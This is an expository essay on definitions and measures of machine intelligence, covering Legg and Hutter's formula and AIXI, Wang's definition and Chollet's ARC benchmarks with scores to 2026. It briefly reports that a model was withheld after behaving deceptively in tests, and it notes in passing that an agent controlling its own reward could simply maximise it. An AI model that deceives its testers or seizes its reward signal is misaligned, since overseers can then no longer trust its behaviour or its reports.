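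Russell's revision changes the definition of a rational agent less than it might seem. The robot still maximises an expected score, and the performance measure still comes from outside it. Russell and Norvig had already noted in 1995 that an agent can do well without explicitly knowing its performance measure. Russell rejects writing down an estimate of what people want, putting it into the machine and treating it as complete.

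AI research has moved partly in this direction. Anca Dragan's talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* describes a shift from assuming that a perfect reward function "falls from the sky" to learning one from human feedback. But a learned reward function can also be wrong, and a system that treats it as certain has the same problem as a machine with a hand-written objective.

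The fourth edition acknowledges that learning what people want is difficult, because their choices result from complex mental processes that are hard to work backwards through. Their preferences may also be inconsistent, within one person or across a group, in which case there may be no single correct performance measure for the machine to learn.

Russell now regrets having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He thinks the term leads people to expect machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable, and to treat alignment as something developers can finish before leaving a system to run on its own. He gave the interview after OpenAI dropped its planned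 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved deceptively in tests.

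## Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence

Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner is perfectly rational, but its world has only two squares. The machine learning theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence by which such a machine would score low. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the sum of an agent's results in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

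### From ten definitions to one

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, most by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, included good sense and adapting to circumstances in his definition. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience". Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, which could mean good grades for one person and success in basketball for another.

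Legg and Hutter found three features that these definitions share. An intelligent individual interacts with an environment. It succeeds at something there, which implies that it has a goal. It also learns, because it does not know everything about the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these features in their informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

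Legg and Hutter's definition is close to McCarthy's, which they list among those most clearly connected to their own. The main addition is the wide range of environments. They left out specific abilities such as planning and abstract reasoning because they regarded intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and thought a machine might produce the same effect with abilities that people lack. Their definition is therefore based on goals, although they built it from descriptions of people.

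### The formula

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout rule are the environment. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. The agent has to work out the goal from the rewards without being told it, as an animal does in training.

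The intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
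- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because a program usually has to list its digits. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it.

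Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers but continues with 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average. The weight depends only on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complex environment would be easy if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

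*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that a preference for simple explanations is advice for an agent that does not know what kind of environment it is in, but this does not mean that simple environments matter more to the people who will use the agent. Even if the shortest program for a realistic hospital took only 1,000 bits, which is surely far too few, a robot that performed perfectly there would gain less than 10<sup>−300</sup> on its score.

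### AIXI and simpler agents

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It uses the weights 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> as its initial probabilities of being in each environment, and updates them as observations and rewards arrive. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every environment that is still possible, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute *K* and there are far too many possible futures to consider. AIXI scores highest partly because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

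Legg and Hutter checked the measure by working out how it would rank some very simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action has been rewarded best after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can exploit at least some regularities in many environments. But this agent fails in an environment that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one, so an agent that remembers two steps scores higher still. An agent that also looks two steps ahead can handle a playground slide, where climbing earns no reward but sliding down afterwards earns far more than resting at the bottom.

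IBM's Deep Blue scores below the simple record-keeper. It plays chess superbly, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter wanted this result because they were measuring general intelligence. They did not know how people would score. They thought people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

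### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity relative to a reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program and has its own programming language. The choice of machine can reverse the order of environments from simplest to most complex. For example, suppose the shortest programs for three environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits on one machine, but 3, 2 and 1 bits on another.

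| Environment | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.55 and B scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so A is more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.175 and B still scores 0.525, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent's behaviour has changed in any environment.

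A theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect *K*. One machine can always imitate another by running a translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But in the formula, each bit of difference changes a weight by a factor of 2, so the two bits in the example can change it by a factor of 4, and ten bits by a factor of 1,024.

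Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the difference can be without such a limit in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as "entirely negative".

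Their main construction starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They then define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to this policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and therefore an enormous weight. A version of AIXI that uses this machine will keep to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never discovers that departing would not end its rewards. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, so does this AIXI, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

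AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum if it uses one reference machine and the measure uses another. Any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of reference machine can also stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Legg and Hutter had cited proofs that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can.

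Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so any ranking of agents across these environments depends on the weights. Wherever two agents choose differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice forever and punishes the second's.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One attempt looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but no such ranking exists. Another idea is to require that a standard machine can imitate the chosen one with a short program, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter's result undermines the claim that the formula gives each agent one objective score, though it does not make every ranking arbitrary in practice,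 since a test can use an ordinary machine and a limited set of environments.

### Computability, computing cost and reward

Nobody can write a program that calculates *K* for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove that they do. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to defining a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. The reply is a good one for a theorist, but anyone who has to measure a real machine must still use an approximation whose error is unknown.

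A second objection is that the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. The environment waits for the agent's action, however long it takes, so the measure would not penalise a chess program for being far too slow for tournament play. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents with identical behaviour receive the same score even if one needs vastly more computation.

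Several other definitions of intelligence include the use of limited resources, but Legg and Hutter considered this either unnecessary or wrong. They argued that if a rat had human abilities, people would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They also had no objection to calling a machine intelligent if it looked up every answer in an impossibly large table. The rat example is convincing, but it concerns brain size rather than the time taken to act, which Russell and Subramanian counted as part of behaviour.

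*Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests restating the definition with the Speed Prior, which gives less weight to environments that take a long time to compute. That would make the definition more practical, but it would not penalise slow agents.

A third objection is that every goal has to be expressed as a reward, a number that the agent tries to increase. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, thought that practically any problem fits this form, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel. But some goals fit badly, such as a rule that a robot must never risk harming a patient, whatever the benefit. If the penalty for harm is finite, a large enough gain makes some tiny risk worth taking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions also exclude such goals, so the restriction is not unique to Legg and Hutter.

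It is also unclear where reward should come from. In people, pain and pleasure arise inside the body, but an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compared to taking drugs. They acknowledged that a more accurate model would have three parts: the agent, the environment and a separate system that assigns rewards. For simplicity, they made that system part of the environment.

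### Tests based on the definition

The first usable test of this kind, the C-test, predates the formula. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published it in 1998. It asks for the missing letter in a sequence and replaces *K* with Levin complexity, which a computer can calculate and which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. The test excludes ambiguous items such as a, b, b, c, c. The next letter there is c if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but d if every letter after a appears twice, and the two rules are about equally simple. Legg and Hutter noted that excluding such items makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. Their main criticism was that the test taker only observes a sequence and never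 acts on anything.

Legg and Veness built a test in which agents do act, and called its score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so this sampling approximates the weights in the formula without calculating *K*. They discarded programs that ran for too long. They also reversed the rewards in half of the environments so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

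Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest runs, of 100,000 turns each, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that ignored its observations, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI did not lead, because it learned more slowly than the others.

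The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols available or swapped the order of observations and rewards. But these were minor variations on the only reference machine they tried. They recognised that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. The ranking matched their expectations, which shows that the test can tell weak learning programs from better ones, but not that it measures intelligence in the ordinary sense. In a related test by other researchers, which used small environments with random patterns, people did no better than simple Q-learning.

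A recent version of the C-test, in Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), uses a language model as the reference machine, so a program is a phrase in ordinary language. A phrase counts for more bits the less probable it is under the model, and the test adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model needs to carry it out. One example begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A short phrase about Mediterranean countries in clockwise order is enough to continue it, whereas a BF program would have to contain the list of countries.

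Producing a sequence from a rule is much easier than finding the rule from the sequence, so a weak model can help to set questions that stronger ones cannot answer. Twelve models took the test, and fewer of them tended to solve the more complex items (rank correlation −0.79). The models' scores also correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Hernández-Orallo deliberately uses a reference machine that contains human culture. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) had already suggested adjusting the complexity measure to reflect knowledge of the world. Using such a machine makes the scores more relevant to what people want from AI, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure that favours no culture or species. Like the original C-test, the new test leaves out action.

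Legg and Hutter no longer apply the formula strictly. Both contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that describes its use of the score as "not literal". The report uses the formula to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI at the end, but it defines the points along the way by comparing machines with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means doing better than large groups of experts in virtually every field. Genewein and colleagues also allow that one could restrict the environments to tasks of present and future human interest, although a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

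### Chen's definition based on prediction

In January 2026, Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* proposed a different universal definition, intended to compare people and AI systems fairly. Chen (2026) judged six existing kinds of definition by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition should be close to the ordinary meaning of the word, exact, useful for further science and simple.

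Chen treats Legg and Hutter's definition as one of several that equate intelligence with adapting to an environment, and objects that such definitions are too broad. Tardigrades, for example, survive extreme cold and pressure, but few people would call them intelligent. Chen also argues that these definitions neglect planning for the future. Neither objection weakens the formula much. A tardigrade would get little reward in environments that require it to learn which actions bring reward, and *V* includes future rewards, so an agent has to plan ahead to do well on the playground slide. Chen is right, however, that nobody can test an agent in every environment, and that any selection of environments may introduce bias.

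Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". It has three parts. Spontaneous prediction means working out possible futures without an external prompt, as in planning. Reactive prediction is rapid, as when someone dodges a lorry. "Gainability" is the capacity to think of possible actions, judge how good their results would be and benefit from them. A weather forecasting system predicts well but does not benefit from its forecasts, so it does not count as intelligent under this definition.

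To measure all this, Chen suggests simulated "microworlds" in which people and machines receive the same information. In a laundry test, they would say when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, and the tester would check how accurate their predictions were and how wet the clothes ended up.

This definition does not use complexity, so it avoids the problem of computing *K*. But Chen gives no rule for choosing the microworlds, or for combining accuracy and benefit into one score. A version of the reference-machine problem therefore remains, since agent A would beat agent B in one set of microworlds and lose in another. Time limits on the tests of reactive prediction would penalise slow agents, but would not measure how much computation a fast agent used. The objection about reward also remains. Chen accepts that benefit depends partly on what the individual values, but a microworld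 allows a fair comparison only if the tester gives everyone the same aim, which amounts to setting a reward.

Chen concludes that the AI agents now widely used in business are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This is hard to reconcile with what such systems can do. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would be very difficult without anticipating the effects of each change. Chen could reply that the AI gained nothing for itself. But then the definition depends on whether a machine has interests of its own, and a machine without any could still be very good at achieving the goals people give it.

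## Definitions based on learning: Wang's proposal and the ARC tests

Legg and Hutter were willing to call a machine intelligent even if it looked up every answer in an impossibly large table. Two definitions published in 2019 exclude such a machine because they base intelligence on learning. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence as adapting with limited knowledge and resources. François Chollet, then at Google, defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills and created a set of puzzles called ARC to measure it.

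### Wang's criteria

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) looks for a working definition to guide research, not a record of how people use the term. Defining AI as whatever AI researchers do can be enough for a conference reviewer, but it would give a research project no direction.

To compare working definitions, Wang uses the four criteria from Carnap that Chen later applied in 2026. For AI, they amount to the following:

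- **Close to common usage.** The definition must apply to an ordinary person and allow for animals, machines and aliens, but it must not apply to a program that sorts a list.
- **Sharp.** It must draw a boundary, or give a way to judge degrees, without relying on undefined words such as "mind" or "thinking".
- **Fruitful.** It must help a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore.
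- **Simple.** A simpler concept is easier to use.

Wang thinks some definitions are better than others, but does not expect everyone to agree on the best one, because a definition can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and researchers weigh the criteria differently.

### Five kinds of AI

Wang sorts working definitions by what they require a machine to have in common with the human mind.

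| Kind | What the machine shares with people | Wang's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The internal workings of the brain | Excludes intelligence in anything not built like a brain |
| Behaviour | Outward behaviour, as in the Turing test | Human behaviour also depends on human biology and culture |
| Capability | The ability to solve certain hard problems | Gives no good reason why those problems need intelligence and others do not |
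| Function | Abilities such as learning, planning and perceiving | Researchers develop each ability separately and then struggle to combine them |
| Principle | A general rule for turning experience into action | Many researchers doubt that one rule can explain so much |

A chess engine that beats everyone but does not play like a person is easier to place in this scheme than in Russell and Norvig's grid, where it was hard to fit under "human behaviour". For Wang, the engine has a human capability without human behaviour.

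The scheme works less well for the last kind, where Wang puts Russell's and Hutter's rational agents and his own proposal. He says that even these resemble people in some respect, but the comparison adds nothing to Legg and Hutter's formula, which does not refer to people.

Wang rejects the common view that all five approaches will eventually lead to the same result. For example, an accurate simulation of a brain would not necessarily behave like a person, because a person's behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. He regards the five as separate fields that share a name for historical reasons.

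### Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang calls an information-processing system intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient if the system does not already know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient if it cannot afford the time or memory that such a procedure needs. A system in this position meets three conditions:

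1. It is finite, so it has to manage a limited speed and memory.
2. It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
3. It is open to tasks and information of any content, including information that conflicts with what it already believes.

A route planner with a complete map and time to compare every route needs no intelligence in this sense, but a driver in an unfamiliar city does if roads close without warning and she has to choose each turn before the lights change.

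Wang uses "adaptation" to mean a single system using its past experience to prepare for the future within its lifetime, so the evolution of a species does not count. He counts the attempt as adaptation whether or not it succeeds, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its experience has adapted even if its surroundings then change and the adjustment makes things worse.

The definition excludes many familiar programs, such as calculators and sorting programs, which follow a fixed procedure known to be correct. Wang does not count checking every possibility as intelligent either, so the definition excludes chess engines that rely on brute force. It also excludes AIXI, which needs unlimited computation, and seems to exclude an image classifier that stops learning when its training ends. McCarthy was willing to call a simple program "somewhat intelligent", but Wang holds that conventional programs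 have no intelligence at all.

He does not mean this as a criticism of such programs, since a fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient where conditions are stable. Intelligence is an advantage only where conditions change, but slowly enough for past experience to be of some use.

Wang built the definition into a program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). It starts with rules of inference but few skills, and divides its time among many tasks according to its experience. It may therefore handle the same question differently the second time. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter also has limited time, but it only sorts mail, so its designers can look for the best program in advance, whereas NARS has to put together a procedure for each case as it arises.

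Wang also concludes that superintelligence makes little sense if intelligence is a set of principles. People who built a machine on those principles would understand them, so he expects the machine to remain understandable however powerful it became. This does not follow. Developers understand how a language model is trained, but Lindsey and colleagues still needed experiments to find out how a model adds 36 and 59.

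### Replies to Wang

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepted Wang's definition as one of several but objected to treating it as the only one. He wants AI to be a "big tent" in which researchers can use different definitions or none. For the field as a whole, he prefers a broad description from a 2016 report he co-wrote. It covers technologies that are inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act but usually work quite differently from the way people do.

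Wang argued that policymakers need a clear definition of AI. Stone replied that AI is not one thing, and that governments should make rules for particular technologies in each sector. That approach narrows the problem of definition but does not remove it, because a rule about AI in hospitals still has to specify which software it covers.

Stone also argued that Wang's definition fails Wang's own test of sharpness, because nobody could apply it without reading the two and a half pages that explain it. The criticism is fair because "adapt to its environment" could also describe a plant growing towards a window. Only the explanation limits the phrase to systems that handle new tasks under time pressure.

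Wang already concedes much of Stone's case by concluding in the article that no working definition is the correct one. They still disagree about whether using one name for different aims does any harm. Wang thinks it does, and gives safety as an example. If designers fix a system's behaviour in advance, regulators can examine the design, but if a system's knowledge comes mainly from experience after it starts running, they need a different approach.

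Rapaport complained that Wang had defined intelligence without saying what makes it artificial. He proposed defining AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that investigates how much of cognition is computable. Wang had already objected to definitions of this kind because "cognition" is vague and because they encourage researchers to study each ability in isolation. Rapaport answered that research will make each ability more precise, and that separate modules could work together under a central coordinator.

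He also questioned the contrast between intelligence and computation. AI programs have used heuristics from the beginning, and a heuristic is itself an algorithm. It solves a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one, so a program can follow a fixed procedure and still cope with too little time. Wang acknowledges that NARS uses algorithms for its individual steps, but says it has no fixed algorithm for a whole type of problem. The contrast therefore depends on the level at which one describes the program, so it is less fundamental than Wang suggests.

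*Defining Artificial Intelligence: a reply to Wang*, from Cambridge, suggested giving task success a slightly larger role in the definition, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Wang left success out because a sensible decision can turn out badly through no fault of the system. That is a reason to ignore a single failure, but few people would call a system intelligent if it kept adapting and never got better at anything.

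### Chollet's definition

Chollet's definition does take success into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared the skill of machines and people at particular tasks. Developers can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would also work on other things, but a chess program may have no such ability.

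He used the same argument to explain why people stop calling a method AI once it works. In his view, the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the chess program, and the program is only what they produced. His argument supports this habit better than Minsky's or McCarthy's definition does.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

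skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system does on new examples of the task after training.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's starting state provides.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts.
- Experience is the useful information it receives during training. Information that it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

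The full formula weights each task by how much people value it, and averages over the tasks.

Suppose two learners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 lessons and the other after 100. The table gives illustrative numbers for both learners and for a program whose developers built in most of the solution.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
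|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three would get the same mark on a test of skill. Chollet's formula gives the fast learner three times the slow learner's score, because the fast learner needed less information to reach the same standard. The scores would be the same even if both took all 100 lessons, because the formula does not count lessons from which the fast learner had nothing left to learn. The pre-programmed system scores lowest because it had almost nothing to work out for itself.

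Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It also leaves out computing time and energy, although Chollet suggested that others might add them. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in dialogue form, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but does not accept that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

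Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet called a human frame of reference "necessary". He compared human intelligence to physical fitness, which is general only within the range of things a human body can do. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. Chollet concluded that any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can currently assess.

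### An ARC puzzle

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, with his definition. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, with R for a red cell, B for a blue cell and dots for empty ones:

```
             Before       After
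Example 1    R . . . B    . . . R B
             . . . . .    . . . . .
             . . . . .    . . . . .
```

Example 2    . . B . .    . . B . .
             . . . . .    . . R . .
             . . R . .    . . . . .

Test         . . . . .    ?
             B . . . R
             . . . . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be that red moves three cells to the right. The second example excludes this, because red moves up one cell. Both examples fit the rule that red moves towards blue until they touch. In the test grid, red should therefore move three cells to the left and stop next to blue. A program that had only learned to move red right or up would fit both examples but fail the test.

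People find this easy partly because they assume the red cell is a single object that continues to exist when it moves and cannot pass through another object. They can also see it as heading for a goal. Chollet took assumptions of this kind from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. The theory covers objects and simple physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He excluded language, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what they mean.

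Chollet based the test on infants' knowledge so that comparisons would be fair. If a puzzle required knowledge that only some test takers had, the result would partly measure that knowledge. Adults have learned different things, but they presumably all started with what infants know. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not established exactly what that is.

This makes ARC partly human-based. A machine can solve the puzzles by any method, as under a goal-based definition, but the designers chose the puzzles to suit knowledge that humans start with. An intelligent alien that did not divide the world into objects might do badly. Chollet noted that other primates share much of this knowledge, so the standard is somewhat broader than human.

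### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, was difficult for AI systems for several years. Models trained to reason at length before answering have since achieved nearly perfect scores, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what those scores mean. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed widely in efficiency, with costs varying by a factor of more than 1,000.

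ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format, but using more computing power helps less in solving it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and holds competitions based on them, tried the puzzles on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. The table shows how scores rose. The 2025 costs come from the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and its online analysis of that year's results.

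| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, the competition winner | 91.25% | not reported |

Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives the winning score, which was measured on hidden puzzles.

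*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which several copies of an open language model each write and test programs to transform the grids. A further step inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in 12 hours on four graphics processors, and Frieder found that no single component accounted for the result.

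### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to Chollet (2026), the best AI systems scored below 1%, while humans could solve all of the games, although not every person necessarily solved them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. The foundation first used the second-best human tester as the standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation revised this because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the minimum number of actions. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, which makes this test closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests.

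Scores rose quickly. In ARC Prize's May analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table combines GPT-6 Astra's results with the later ones Faisal reports.

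| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the whole test cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. More reasoning lowered the cost because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort.

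Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's score to the harness. The harness clearly matters, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. But Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, which was already far above anything models had achieved in May. Keeping earlier reasoning is also not much of an unfair advantage, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a few moves ago.

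### What the high scores show

Chollet argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general intelligence and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. High scores make the fairness claim harder to defend. In 2019, he wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. His formula counts what language models learn from enormous amounts of text as priors, because they learn it before the test begins. Nobody knows how to measure how much this knowledge helps with a given puzzle, so a high score cannot be converted into a score for intelligence as he defined it.

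Developers can also prepare a system for a test format they know. The winning system in 2025 relied heavily on artificially generated training data, and *ARC Prize 2025* warned of a form of overfitting that depends on what models already know. Wang had objected to giving machines human IQ tests for a similar reason. A person who does well on one is probably a good learner, but developers can build or train a machine to do well on the test and nothing else. A more modest result from 2026 may be more informative in this respect, because the model was trained from scratch and so lacked a language model's general knowledge. With only 76 million parameters, it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

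The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain by preparation. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it did so by writing down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, did not train on the test games. It tried out ideas in short bursts and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Both systems learned during the test. Frieder's also worked with limited hardware, a deadline and games it had not seen. This comes close to Wang's conditions, although the system was not open to tasks of every kind.

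It is less clear how far this ability extends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. *PotARCin* questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

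Low scores were also a poor guide to what else a model could do. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics while it was doing badly on these games. Its low score did show a real weakness at learning unfamiliar games in that setup.

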